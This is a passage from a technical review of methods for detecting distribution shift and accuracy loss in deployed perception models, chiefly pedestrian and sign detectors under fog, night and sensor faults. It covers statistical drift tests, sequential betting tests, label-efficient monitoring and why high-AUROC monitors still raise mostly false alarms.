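Covariate shift could also explain the same 32 per cent. In that case, a region without the shape holds a pedestrian as often as before, about 5.3 per cent of the time, but there are fewer such regions, so the misses fall slightly, to 36 per thousand. The unlabelled data are identical under both explanations. Garg and colleagues prove the general point with a mixture of two bell curves, for which any method that estimates the error correctly under one assumption gets it wrong under the other.

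The label shift calculation can mislead in fog. Suppose that pedestrians are as common as before, but fog hides the shape so that it appears in only 40 per cent of their regions. The detector now reports 22 per cent of regions. Because the formula treats the fall in reports as a fall in the number of pedestrians, it gives $\pi = 0.05$ and an estimate of 20 misses per thousand, while the true number has risen from 40 to 60.

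Many practical methods use the model's confidence instead. Garg and colleagues choose a confidence threshold so that the share of validation images below it equals the model's error rate on the validation set. If that rate is 5 per cent, and 9 per cent of new images later fall below the threshold, the estimated error rate on the new images is 9 per cent. Across image and text datasets with several kinds of shift, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method relies on confidence falling as errors rise, so it would fail on a detector that becomes confidently wrong. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like all others, must fail on some shifts.

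Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, ask whether a more cautious model could avoid the problem. A classifier can return a set of plausible classes instead of a single one, and returning every class is always safe but useless. They construct two worlds with the same inputs and the same old labelled data. In the first, a class also occurs among some inputs where it is absent in the second. Without new labels, a rule can be safe in both worlds only if it includes that class for those inputs, which makes its sets larger than necessary in the second.

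A modest number of labels solves this problem. Suppose the procedure must guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, 90 per cent coverage of each of ten classes at once. It then needs at least 57 labelled examples of each class before it can exclude any class from a set. The number of labels needed to estimate the ideal cut-offs to within a given tolerance grows with the inverse square of that tolerance.

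### Tests on the inputs

A drift detector measures the distance between recent data and a reference, then calibrates the result, as *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026) describes. Four common tests differ mainly in the distance they use.

The population stability index, or PSI, comes from credit scoring. Engineers divide a quantity such as image brightness into groups and compare the share of data in each group before, $a_i$, and now, $b_i$:

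$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_i (b_i - a_i)\,\ln\frac{b_i}{a_i}.$$

The population stability index measures how much the shares of data in each bin differ between two samples. It is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. According to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), a value below 0.1 customarily means no substantial change, and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data quality measures in medicine, puts the threshold for substantial change at 0.2.

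Suppose fog rises from 1 to 3 per cent of frames and a weather classifier correctly sorts the frames into foggy and clear. The foggy group contributes $0.02 \times \ln 3 \approx 0.022$ to the PSI, and the clear group adds only 0.0004. The total of about 0.02 is far below 0.1, although fog is three times as common. If the detector misses 10 per cent of pedestrians in fog, the number it misses there also triples. PSI gives little weight to rare conditions because they make up a small share of frames.

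A drift measure can also signal a large change when the model's outputs hardly change. Suppose a camera update brightens every image by one standard deviation of the old brightness values, but the detector first subtracts each image's average brightness, so its outputs stay nearly the same. If the brightness values follow a bell curve and engineers divide the old values into ten groups of equal size, the PSI is about 0.93, nearly four times the threshold for a substantial change.

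The customary boundaries also ignore sample size, which the critical review calls a serious defect. When nothing has changed, PSI still averages roughly $(B-1)(1/n+1/m)$ for $B$ groups and windows of $n$ and $m$ independent images. With ten groups and 100 images in each window, that average is 0.18, which would count as a small change. With two groups and 10,000 images in each window, PSI exceeds 0.0008 by chance only 5 per cent of the time, so the fog example's 0.02 is overwhelming evidence of a change, even though it is below the fixed boundary of 0.1.

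The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test avoids the choice of groups. For every value $v$ of a quantity, it compares the share of old data at or below $v$ with the share of new data, and it takes the largest gap:

$$D = \max_v \left|F_{\text{new}}(v) - F_{\text{old}}(v)\right|.$$

With $n$ independent images in each window, the gap is significant at the 5 per cent level if it exceeds about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$. This threshold is 0.061 for 1,000 images and 0.019 for 10,000. Replacing 2 per cent of clear frames with foggy ones can't move any of these shares by more than 0.02, so the test would only just detect the extra fog even with 10,000 images. Because the test examines one quantity at a time, it can also miss a change in how two quantities are related, such as dark images becoming blurred while the overall amounts of darkness and blur stay the same.

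Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares many quantities at once. It needs a kernel $k$, a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and is usually close to 1 for near-identical inputs and close to 0 for very different ones. With $x, x'$ from the old data and $z, z'$ from the new,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,z)].$$

If old and new images come from the same distribution, an old image is on average as similar to a new one as to another old one, and the expression is zero. For suitable kernels, it is zero only in that case. To see how large a value chance can produce, engineers pool the images, split them at random into two windows many times, and recompute the value for each split. They usually apply the test to a network's internal representation of each image, since pixel values are a poor measure of similarity. The test is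 less sensitive if that representation leaves out what has changed. It is also less sensitive to changes that affect few images. If the share of foggy images rises by 2 percentage points, the squared discrepancy is only $0.02^2$, or 1/2,500, of its value between all-foggy and all-clear data.

Engineers can also train a classifier to tell old images from new. They take equal numbers of each, train on part of them and measure accuracy on the rest. Accuracy clearly above 50 per cent means the distributions differ. Engineers can also use the images that the classifier most confidently identifies as new to decide what annotators should look at. For the rise in fog, however, even the best possible classifier could reach only 51 per cent, because the old and new distributions overlap by 98 per cent. At that accuracy, engineers would need about 6,800 held-out images for an even chance of a significant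 result. If the new images carry a different time stamp in one corner, the classifier would tell them apart almost perfectly, even though the change is harmless.

With enough data, all these tests detect differences that don't matter in practice, and a stream of driving images always contains some. Successive frames are also correlated, so a test that treats them as independent will mistake a few unusual drives for many changes. *Request-and-Reverify* (2018) names false positives as the major drawback of label-free detectors, because noise and real changes are hard to tell apart.

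### A year of weekly tests

Even a correctly calibrated test produces false alarms if engineers run it often enough. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate per test, the chance of at least one false alarm in 52 independent weekly tests is

$$1 - 0.95^{52} \approx 0.93.$$

If nothing has drifted, a weekly test at the 5% significance level would raise an average of 2.6 false alarms a year, and each would require an investigation. Testing 20 quantities each week at the same level would raise the average to 52 a year.

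Engineers can keep the overall chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent by dividing it among the 52 weekly tests, which gives each a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent. However, this makes each test less sensitive. It also requires engineers to know in advance how many tests they will run, and monitoring has no natural end date.

Labelled data raise the same difficulty. Suppose an engineer recalculates the error rate and its 95 per cent interval after every new label and reacts as soon as the interval excludes the acceptable rate. The interval is valid only if the number of labels is fixed beforehand. With repeated checks, it will eventually exclude the acceptable rate by chance, even if the true error rate equals it.

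### Testing by betting

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use a test that remains valid however often engineers look. It treats monitoring as a series of bets against the claim that the error rate is acceptable. Let $\varepsilon$ be the highest acceptable error rate and $z_i$ the loss on the $i$-th labelled example, here 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, chooses a stake $\lambda_i$ before seeing each label, and after $t$ labels has

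$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\big(1+\lambda_i(z_i-\varepsilon)\big).$$

Each error increases the wealth, and each correct answer reduces it a little. The stake must be at least 0 and below $1/\varepsilon$, so that the wealth can't become negative. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated probability of a false alarm.

If the true error rate is $p$, one bet multiplies the wealth by $1+\lambda(p-\varepsilon)$ on average. As long as $p$ is at most $\varepsilon$, this factor is at most 1, and no betting strategy can expect a profit. Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, turns this into a limit on the whole path of the wealth:

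$$P\left(M_t \geq \tfrac{1}{\alpha} \text{ for some } t\right) \leq \alpha.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the wealth has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20. This bound holds whenever an engineer checks or stops, however long monitoring runs, whereas each weekly test has a separate 5 per cent chance of a false alarm.

The number of labels needed depends on how far the error rate rises. If it is constant at $p$, the best fixed stake is $(p-\varepsilon)/(\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon))$, and the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

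$$p\ln\frac{p}{\varepsilon} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\varepsilon}$$

per label. For an acceptable rate of 5 per cent and a true rate of 10 per cent, the stake is about 1.05. An error then doubles the wealth and a correct answer takes away 5.3 per cent. The logarithm grows by 0.0207 per label and has to reach $\ln 20 \approx 3.00$, which takes about 145 labels. A rise to 20 per cent takes about 21 labels, and a rise to 7.5 per cent about 520. The test works in the same way for a reward model. If 30 per cent disagreement with people's choices is acceptable, detecting a rise to 40 per cent takes about 133 comparisons.

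These figures assume that the bettor knows the new error rate and starts when the error rises. A fixed stake loses money while the model performs well. If the detector first misses only 2 per cent of pedestrians for 100 labels, the wealth falls to about 0.02, and detecting the later rise to 10 per cent takes some 330 labels instead of 145. Timans and colleagues therefore choose each stake from the mean $\hat\mu$ and variance $\hat\sigma^2$ of the losses so far:

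$$\lambda = \frac{\hat\mu-\varepsilon}{\hat\sigma^2+(\hat\mu-\varepsilon)^2},$$

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of $1/(2\varepsilon)$. When recent results are good the stake is zero, and the wealth stays where it is. The formula is an approximation and rather timid. At a true rate of 10 per cent, it gives a stake of 0.54 even with perfect estimates, and the alarm takes about 178 labels.

The guarantee also requires that the loss lie between 0 and 1, and each stake may depend only on earlier results. The examples don't have to be independent, and the shift may be sudden or gradual and of any type, including concept drift. But the labelled examples must represent the data whose error rate matters. If annotators choose images that look difficult, the monitor measures the error rate on difficult images.

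No similar guarantee covers missed or late detection. Timans and colleagues prove that an alarm comes eventually if the error rate stays clearly too high, but no single limit on the delay holds for every shift.

### Waiting for labels

The calculation above counts labels, but a developer needs to know how many days detection will take. Timans and colleagues assume that the correct label arrives immediately after each decision, which *Request-and-Reverify* calls typically over-optimistic. *STUDD* (2021), a paper on a label-free detector, says that in many applications labels arrive too late to be useful or not at all.

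Suppose annotators label 20 randomly chosen images of pedestrians a day and return each batch after two weeks. Collecting 145 labels takes a little over seven days, so the alarm comes about three weeks after the error rate doubles. Hiring more annotators shortens the collection time but not the two-week delay. If they labelled 200 images a day, the alarm would still come more than two weeks after the error rate doubled.

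A fault that appears only in fog takes much longer to detect. If 1 per cent of the images are foggy, random sampling supplies one foggy image every five days. Detecting a rise in the foggy miss rate from an acceptable 10 per cent to 20 per cent takes about 67 labels, or eleven months. If a weather classifier selects foggy images and the annotators label only those, collecting the same number takes less than four days. The classifier can't measure error, but it can be used without labels to choose which images to annotate. The result applies only to images that the classifier recognises as foggy.

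Late labels don't invalidate the betting test as long as each stake uses only labels that have already arrived and the order of arrival is unrelated to the errors. The second condition can fail without anyone noticing. If annotators send hard images to a second reviewer, the labels for easy images come back first and make the detector look better than it is. The labels for hard images then arrive together and can set off a false alarm.

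### The betting test on shifting data

Timans and colleagues tested the method on a model that flags unfamiliar images. The familiar images came from CIFAR-10, and the unfamiliar ones were photographs of house numbers, whose share rose by 5 percentage points every 200 steps. They set both the acceptable error rate and the tolerated false-alarm probability at 10 per cent. They monitored many possible flagging thresholds in parallel, each with its own wealth, and compared the betting test with a plain running average that raised an alarm when it passed 10 per cent. The table gives the results for a window of the last 50 steps, averaged over 50 runs and all thresholds.

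| Labels per step | Betting test: delay in steps | Labels used during the delay | Running average: delay in steps | Thresholds with too many false alarms, running average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 349 | 349 | 77 | 71% |
| 10 | 176 | 1,760 | 68 | 4% |
| 50 | 131 | 6,550 | 74 | 0% |

The betting test raised no false alarms in this experiment, although its guarantee allows some, which suggests that it was slower than necessary. With one label per step, the running average was much faster but useless as an alarm, because its false-alarm rate was above the tolerated level at most thresholds. With 50 labels per step, the running average was both reliable and faster than the betting test, but this may not hold on other data. Using more labels per step made the betting test detect drift sooner but required far more labels in total, so it makes sense only when labels are cheap and time is short.

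When the house numbers arrived all at once, the betting test took about 90 steps to detect them, with one label per step. Much of that delay probably came from the first 100 steps, when no monitor was allowed to raise an alarm.

Timans and colleagues also used satellite images from 2013 to 2017, with a classifier trained on earlier years. They again allowed the model's set of plausible land uses to omit the correct one 10 per cent of the time. With one label per step and a year-long window, the average delay before an alarm was 239 steps, or about eight months at their simulated rate of one image a day. The standard deviation was 280 steps, so for some thresholds the alarm came far later. The running average took 137 steps, but it raised too many false alarms at about 3 per cent of thresholds.

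The guarantee applies to each threshold separately. A developer who monitors 100 thresholds should expect some false alarms, and the guarantee doesn't cover the error rate of a threshold picked during monitoring because it looks safe.

### Combining few labels with many predictions

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the need for labels by adding a second model. This helper supplies synthetic labels for the unlabelled data, and a few human labels measure how wrong the helper is. At each step there are $n$ labelled and $N$ unlabelled examples. Let $\ell$ be the loss according to the human label and $\tilde\ell$ the loss according to the helper's. The estimated error is

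$$\hat R = \frac{c}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde\ell_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\ell_i - c\,\tilde\ell_i\big),$$

where $c$ sets how much the estimate relies on the helper. Suppose that $c = 1$ and that, by the helper's labels, the detector misses 6 per cent of pedestrians in the unlabelled images. In the labelled images it misses 7 per cent by the helper's labels and 9 per cent by the human ones. The helper's figure is 2 points too low there, so the estimate is 6 + 2 = 8 per cent.

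The estimate is right on average for any value of $c$ and any helper, because the correction removes the helper's bias. A good helper makes the estimate more precise. If the helper's losses have a correlation of 0.8 with the true ones and there are 15 unlabelled examples for each labelled one, the best $c$ cuts the variance to 40 per cent of what the labels alone would give, equivalent to having 2.5 times as many labels. If the helper's losses are unrelated to the true ones, the best $c$ is zero, and the method uses only the human labels. Zhang and colleagues estimate $c$ from earlier steps only, for the same reason that a bettor must choose the stake before seeing the label.

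Before deployment, the monitor calculates an upper bound on the normal error rate. During deployment, it calculates a lower bound on the average error rate since monitoring began, and this lower bound holds simultaneously at all times. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the developer's chosen tolerance, so an alarm is direct evidence of a harmful shift. The proof assumes that the loss is bounded and that the labelled and unlabelled examples at each step are independent draws from the same distribution, but that distribution can change in any way between steps.

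Averaging the error rate since the start makes the monitor slow to react to a late change. If the error rate is 5 per cent for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 10 per cent, the average takes another 667 steps to reach an alarm level of 7 per cent, before any allowance for uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues chose to track this average because they want to detect persistent deterioration, while Timans and colleagues test the error rate at each moment.

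In the main image experiment, noise in CIFAR-10 images grew gradually, and a much deeper network served as the helper. Each step supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled images. The true average error passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the same kind of monitor using only human labels did so at about step 800. A label-free monitor never raised one. The helper shortened the delay from about 200 steps to 160, which is useful but much less than the fall in variance might suggest. This is partly because the correction widens the range of values each estimate can take, and the bounds have to allow for that. These results used a false-alarm budget of 25 per cent, which many developers would find too high. A stricter budget would lengthen all the delays.

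A second experiment monitored a small language model that answered questions. Harder questions began at step 200, and the true average error passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised its alarm at about step 500 and the labels-only monitor at about 530. The choice of helper mattered more here. The alarm took an average of 509 steps with the weakest helper and 450 with GPT-4.1, the strongest. With $c$ fixed at 1, it took 528 steps with the weakest helper, almost no better than with no helper.

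A helper for a pedestrian detector could be a larger network that runs offline and also uses laser data or later frames. It may fail in the same fog as the detector, and its labels would then match the detector's mistakes. The human labels correct for this on average only if they include enough foggy images.

The helper's labels are available immediately, but the correction can't be made until the annotators provide theirs. Zhang and colleagues also considered human labels that arrive only every $k$ steps. For the steps in between, they use a label-free bound that assumes a limit on how often the model's own warning signals are wrong. The longer the gaps between human labels, the more the alarm depends on that assumption, which developers can't check without labels.

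## Experiments on perception under changed weather, light and sensors

In a controlled experiment, researchers know when the conditions changed and what the right answers are, so they can measure how much accuracy a perception model loses and check whether a monitor that doesn't use labels would have raised an alarm. Most studies do only one of these. Evidence on accuracy loss is plentiful, but much of the evidence on monitors comes from simulators or very small images.

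### From clear days to fog, rain, snow and night

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime driving images from the BDD100K dataset, then tested them without further training on real images of bad weather and darkness from the ACDC dataset. Three of the detectors belong to YOLO, a family of fast networks that find and classify objects in a single pass. The other two are Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them, and DETR, which uses a transformer, the kind of network behind language models.

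The table shows each detector's mean average precision on clear days and how far it fell in each condition, as a percentage of the clear-day score. A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and its overlap with the labelled box is more than half of the total area the two cover.

| Detector | Clear-day score | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.60 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% |
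| YOLOv8m | 0.67 | 0% | 25% | 23% | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 0.68 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% |
| DETR | 0.28 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% |

Every detector's score fell by at least half at night, but each score is an average that gives equal weight to cars, buses, trucks and people, and the night images contain only 22 trucks, of which YOLO11m found five. For cars and people alone, YOLO11m's score fell by 27 per cent instead of 54.

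In fog, the average across object classes makes the loss look too small. YOLO11m's score for people fell by 10 per cent, but the average hid this because the model happened to score better on the only 23 buses in the foggy images than on buses in clear weather. Across the five detectors, the score for people fell by 9 to 13 per cent in fog and by 35 to 49 per cent at night. YOLO11m found 55 per cent of the labelled people on clear days, 45 per cent in fog and 36 per cent at night.

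The comparison also mixes weather with a change of dataset, because the clear images come from BDD100K and all the others from ACDC. The change of dataset probably had little effect on car detection, since YOLO11m scored 0.83 on cars both in BDD100K's clear weather and in ACDC's fog. The number of people per image also differs, at about 1.2 in the clear test set, 0.5 in the foggy one and 1.7 in the night one. This may reflect where the recording cars drove more than the weather, but it means that the experiment combines covariate shift with label shift, as a real change of season might.

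### A stop sign in simulated fog

A simulator can change the weather and leave everything else the same. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, used the driving simulator CARLA. A simulated car approached a stop sign at 30 miles an hour while five detectors, all trained on ordinary photographs, processed its camera images. The researchers averaged the detectors' confidence that a stop sign was present. They required this average to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance, which they calculated from the speed $s$ in kilometres per hour, the reaction time $r$ in seconds and the friction $f$ of the road:

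$$d = \frac{s\,r}{3.6} + \frac{s^2}{250 f}.$$

For a reaction time of one second and dry asphalt, this gives about 26 metres.

The first set of experiments combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun direction and sun altitude with four degrees of obstruction of the sign, giving 972 scenarios. Fog density and sun altitude had the most effect among the weather parameters. The lowest sun altitude was 10 degrees below the horizon, so the sun altitude result mainly shows the effect of darkness and agrees with the large losses at night on real images. YOLOv8's confidence fell as fog density rose from 0 to 67 per cent, whether or not something blocked the sign. A second set of 1,056 scenarios added more extreme weather and altered signs.

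Vassilev and colleagues report individual scenarios, not an average loss. In clear weather, with a parked ambulance hiding part of the sign, the average confidence passed 0.75 only when the car was less than 13.55 metres away. With the same ambulance in darkness, cloud, rain and fog, it passed 0.75 at 11 to 12 metres, which the car covers in less than a second. Both results are dangerous, but the ambulance alone accounts for most of the delay.

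The test may be too lenient in rain, because the researchers used the dry-road stopping distance in every scenario. Their formula gives 51 metres for wet asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.25. A detector that recognised the sign at 30 metres in heavy rain would pass the test but leave the car too little room to stop.

### What simulated weather leaves out

Fog was one of the most damaging conditions in the simulator but hardly affected the average scores on ACDC. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the simulated fog may have been much thicker than the real fog. Vassilev and colleagues also measured confidence in one sign at each distance and found larger effects further away, whereas average precision covers all labelled objects, including those close to the car. Fog is therefore too broad a category for a validation slice unless developers also record how far the camera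 can see.

Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that CARLA's images are not photorealistic, that its weather effects are simplified, and that its cameras lack the motion blur of real cameras at speed. In one scenario, the car faces intense glare from a sun that is supposedly 10 degrees below the horizon. They also drove a real car towards a stop sign twice, both times with a person standing in front of the sign, so these drives support the findings on obstruction but provide no evidence about fog.

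Many other studies add artificial fog or noise to recorded images. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports that the accuracy of four detectors fell steadily as such corruptions became more severe. Corruptions designed to test robustness generally lowered accuracy more than distortions designed to imitate plausible losses of image quality did, so a severity level does not correspond to a fixed amount of degradation on the road.

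The effect also depends on the model. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) applied the same artificial fog, at the highest severity, to models that plan a car's path directly from sensor data. The average error in the planned position rose from 0.94 to 1.03 metres for one model and from 3.28 to 5.77 metres for another.

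Adding fog to a recorded image doesn't change what was happening in the scene. In real fog, drivers slow down and switch on their lights, and in real rain, pedestrians put up umbrellas. Random noise added to images also changes from frame to frame, whereas a water drop on the lens can block the same part of the view for minutes.

Hossain, Ahammed and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Drift-Aware Computer Vision Architecture for Autonomous Driving*, cite their own 2024 conference paper as reporting that drift reduced a YOLO model's accuracy by almost 40 per cent. In their 2025 experiment, YOLOv8's accuracy fell from 99 to 81 per cent on 600 CARLA images of road signs with altered shapes, changed daylight or added noise. Both figures come from synthetic data and depend on which alterations the researchers chose, so neither estimates the loss on a real road.

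### Dirty lenses and missing laser returns

Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, tested sensor faults on a detector that combines cameras with lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. They blurred parts of the camera images in the pattern of dirt on real lenses, and separately deleted lidar points at random. They didn't retrain the detector, and they scored it by mean average precision on a scale from 0 to 100.

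| Sensors in use | No fault | Moderately dirty cameras | Heavy loss of lidar points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | 35.6 | 20.9 | |
| Lidar only | 64.7 | | 34.1 |
| Both | 68.5 | 65.7 | 50.1 |

Dirt lowered the camera-only version's score by 41 per cent but the combined version's by only 4 per cent, because the lidar made up for most of the loss. This redundancy makes the car safer, but an engineer who tracked only the combined detector's accuracy could easily miss a 4 per cent fall, even though the cameras had become a much poorer backup for the lidar. Developers can avoid this by testing each sensor separately. Kumar and colleagues never applied both faults at once, although wet snow could cover the cameras and the lidar together.

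The lidar-only version lost accuracy sharply only when many points were missing. *A Sensor-Aware Phenomenological Framework for Lidar Degradation Simulation and SLAM Robustness Evaluation* (2025) found a similar threshold in software that uses lidar to build a map and track the scanner's position within it. With one scanner, the position error stayed at about 0.16 metres under light and moderate degradation, then jumped to between 4 and 7 metres at extreme levels. Monitoring the error would give little warning of this jump. The study recommends monitoring the number of laser returns, which falls earlier and can be counted without labels, and how much of the field of view the scanner still covers.

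Some detectors produce a comparable signal. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) describes one that changes how heavily it weights its internal components as lidar data disappear. These weights follow the density of lidar points, so engineers could log them as a sign of a sensor fault. As more regions containing objects lost their lidar returns, the detector's lead over a standard version grew from 3.9 to 8.9 points.

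Results from different studies of sensor faults are hard to compare. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) notes that the standard benchmarks differ in how they create faults and define severity. Randomly deleting lidar points, for instance, thins them evenly, whereas real fog mostly removes returns from distant objects and can add false ones close to the car.

None of these experiments replaced a camera with a newer one. The closest evidence comes from the test on other sensor data described earlier, in which precision fell on unseen devices.

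### Shift detectors on images

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) is an early comparison of methods for detecting changes in images without labels. It used CIFAR-10 and a set of handwritten digits. Each method reduced an image to a few numbers and then applied a statistical test to them, such as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test or maximum mean discrepancy. The researchers added noise, altered the images in other ways or removed examples of one class. They varied the strength of each change, the share of images it affected (10, 50 or 100 per cent) and the number of new images available, from 10 to 10,000.

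The best results came from using the outputs of a classifier already trained on the old data. The classifier turns each image into ten numbers, its probabilities for the ten classes. One version tests each number separately and divides the 5 per cent false-alarm rate among the ten tests. The method's theory assumes label shift, but the method also worked well for other changes, which may be because a trained classifier discards much of the variation that is irrelevant to its task. For the same reason, the method can't detect a change that leaves the classifier's outputs unchanged. Rabanser and colleagues concede that such changes are easy to construct but think them very unlikely unless someone designs them.

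One way to check whether a shift is harmful is to train a classifier to tell old images from new ones, then measure the original model's accuracy on the images the classifier most confidently identifies as new. This needs few labels but will often overstate the average harm, because those images are the most unusual.

Drift was easier to detect in these experiments than it would be when monitoring a car. Even the smallest shifts affected 10 per cent of the images, compared with 2 per cent in the earlier fog example, and the images were independent of each other, unlike successive video frames.

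### Monitors that depend on a detection

Another approach is to run several models on the same image and treat disagreement as a warning. Vassilev and colleagues measured the standard deviation of five detectors' confidence. It was often high in bad conditions, such as rain at night with the sign partly hidden, but it gave no warning when all the detectors failed together. In the real drive at 25 miles an hour, none of the detectors had found the sign at the stopping distance of 19 metres, so the average confidence was about zero and the standard deviation was very small. The researchers recognise that low disagreement combined with low confidence indicates a failure of the whole system. However, they could identify this failure only because they knew the sign was there, since nothing in the detectors' output at run time shows that an object was missed.

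Hossain and colleagues used a second network to classify the road signs that YOLO found, and the system switches to a safe state if the two disagree. They report that this would happen in 120 of their 600 altered images and that both networks were wrong in only two. These counts don't fit their other results, because they also report that the second network corrected 105 of YOLO's 112 errors, which leaves seven uncorrected. They tested the combination only on altered images, so its false-alarm rate on normal ones is unknown. If YOLO finds nothing, the second network doesn't run, so a missed sign can't cause an alarm.

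Confidence scores also fail to reveal missed pedestrians. Mahin and colleagues calculated the expected calibration error, the average gap between a detector's confidence in its boxes and the share of those boxes that are correct. For YOLO11m it was 0.021 on clear days and 0.014 at night, so the detector's confidence was slightly more reliable at night, even though it found far fewer people. Missed pedestrians don't affect this error because it is calculated only from the boxes that the detector draws.

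### A gradient as a measure of unfamiliarity

*Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) presents a monitor for trajectory prediction, the step after perception, in which a model forecasts where other road users will go. The model's real error is unknown until the future arrives, so the monitor uses a task whose answer is already available. It splits a vehicle's observed path into an earlier half $x_1$ and a later half $x_2$. The original model's encoder, which turns a path and its surroundings into an internal representation, stays frozen, and a new decoder learns to predict $x_2$ from the encoder's representation of $x_1$.

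On the road, the monitor makes this prediction and compares it with what the vehicle did. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the decoder gave to the later half:

$$L = -\log p(x_2 \mid x_1).$$

The monitor then calculates how strongly this loss would respond to small changes in $h$, the input to the decoder's last layer. The score is the length of that gradient:

$$S = \left\|\nabla_h L\right\|_2.$$

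A large value means the internal representation would need a large correction to fit the observed path. The calculation takes 3 to 4 milliseconds. The loss itself was almost useless as a warning, possibly because some ordinary paths are also hard to predict.

De Vita and colleagues tested the score on three kinds of data. Shifts is a dataset of recorded driving whose test data include two cities and three kinds of weather (rain, sleet and snow) that were absent from training. They also removed left turns, right turns or fast driving from Argoverse, another driving dataset, before training and then tested whether the score could identify the missing type. In a simple highway simulator, they compared 1,000 safe episodes with 1,000 that ended in a collision, and took the score one second before impact. The table gives the AUROC, another name for AUC, on which guessing scores 50 per cent.

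| Data | What the score had to identify | Gradient score | Best alternative tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | New cities and weather | 71.0% | 56.8% |
| Argoverse | Right turns | 71.3% | 61.0% |
| Argoverse | Left turns | 70.3% | 55.2% |
| Argoverse | Fast driving | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Simulator | Collision while merging | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Simulator | Collision at an intersection | 96.1% | 67.9% |
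| Simulator | Collision at a roundabout | 95.8% | 91.1% |

The results were much better in the simulator than on recorded driving, which is a reason not to expect 96 per cent on a real road. The gap may be partly because an imminent collision is easier to recognise than a new city. The Shifts figure measures only how well the score separates unfamiliar conditions from familiar ones, not whether the forecasts were worse when the score was high.

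On Argoverse, the unfamiliar paths often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones, the opposite of what the method predicts. De Vita and colleagues think that removing so many paths disrupted the training. A developer who set an alarm for high scores would miss many of the unfamiliar paths, and would need examples of the shift to discover that they often scored lower than the familiar ones.

### Why a high AUROC can still mean mostly false alarms

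A monitor with a threshold raises an alarm for some share of the shifted scenes and some share of the ordinary ones. Plotting one against the other for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, and AUROC is the area under it. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen shifted scene has a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(S_{\text{shifted}} > S_{\text{ordinary}}).$$

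A monitor's AUROC doesn't depend on how common shifted scenes are, but the proportion of its alarms that are false does. Suppose that a monitor has an AUROC of 96 per cent and that the scores of dangerous and safe scenes follow bell curves of equal width. Their centres are then about 2.5 standard deviations apart, and a threshold that detects 90 per cent of the dangerous scenes also flags about 12 per cent of the safe ones. With 1,000 scenes of each kind, as in the simulator test, this gives 900 correct alarms and about 120 false ones.

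Dangerous scenes are rare on the road. If one scene in 1,000 is dangerous, 100,000 scenes include 100 that are. The monitor detects 90 of them but also raises about 11,600 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct. Raising the threshold until only one safe scene in 1,000 causes an alarm cuts the false alarms to about 100. The monitor then detects about 27 of the 100 dangerous scenes, and roughly four alarms in five are still false.

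A drift monitor can avoid some of this problem by averaging scores over many scenes. With an AUROC of 71 per cent, as on Shifts, the mean scores of shifted and ordinary scenes are about 0.78 standard deviations apart. That gap is too small to judge a single scene, because a threshold that detects 90 per cent of shifted scenes would also flag about 69 per cent of ordinary ones. But if a whole fleet moves to a new city, every scene is shifted, and averaging about 14 independent scenes gives a 90 per cent chance of detecting the change, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm.

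If only 1 per cent of the scenes are shifted, the average moves a hundredth as far and the number of scenes needed grows 10,000-fold, to about 140,000. A modest AUROC can therefore be enough to detect a change that affects all of a fleet's data, such as a camera replacement, but not one confined to rare conditions.

### Models that adapt on the road

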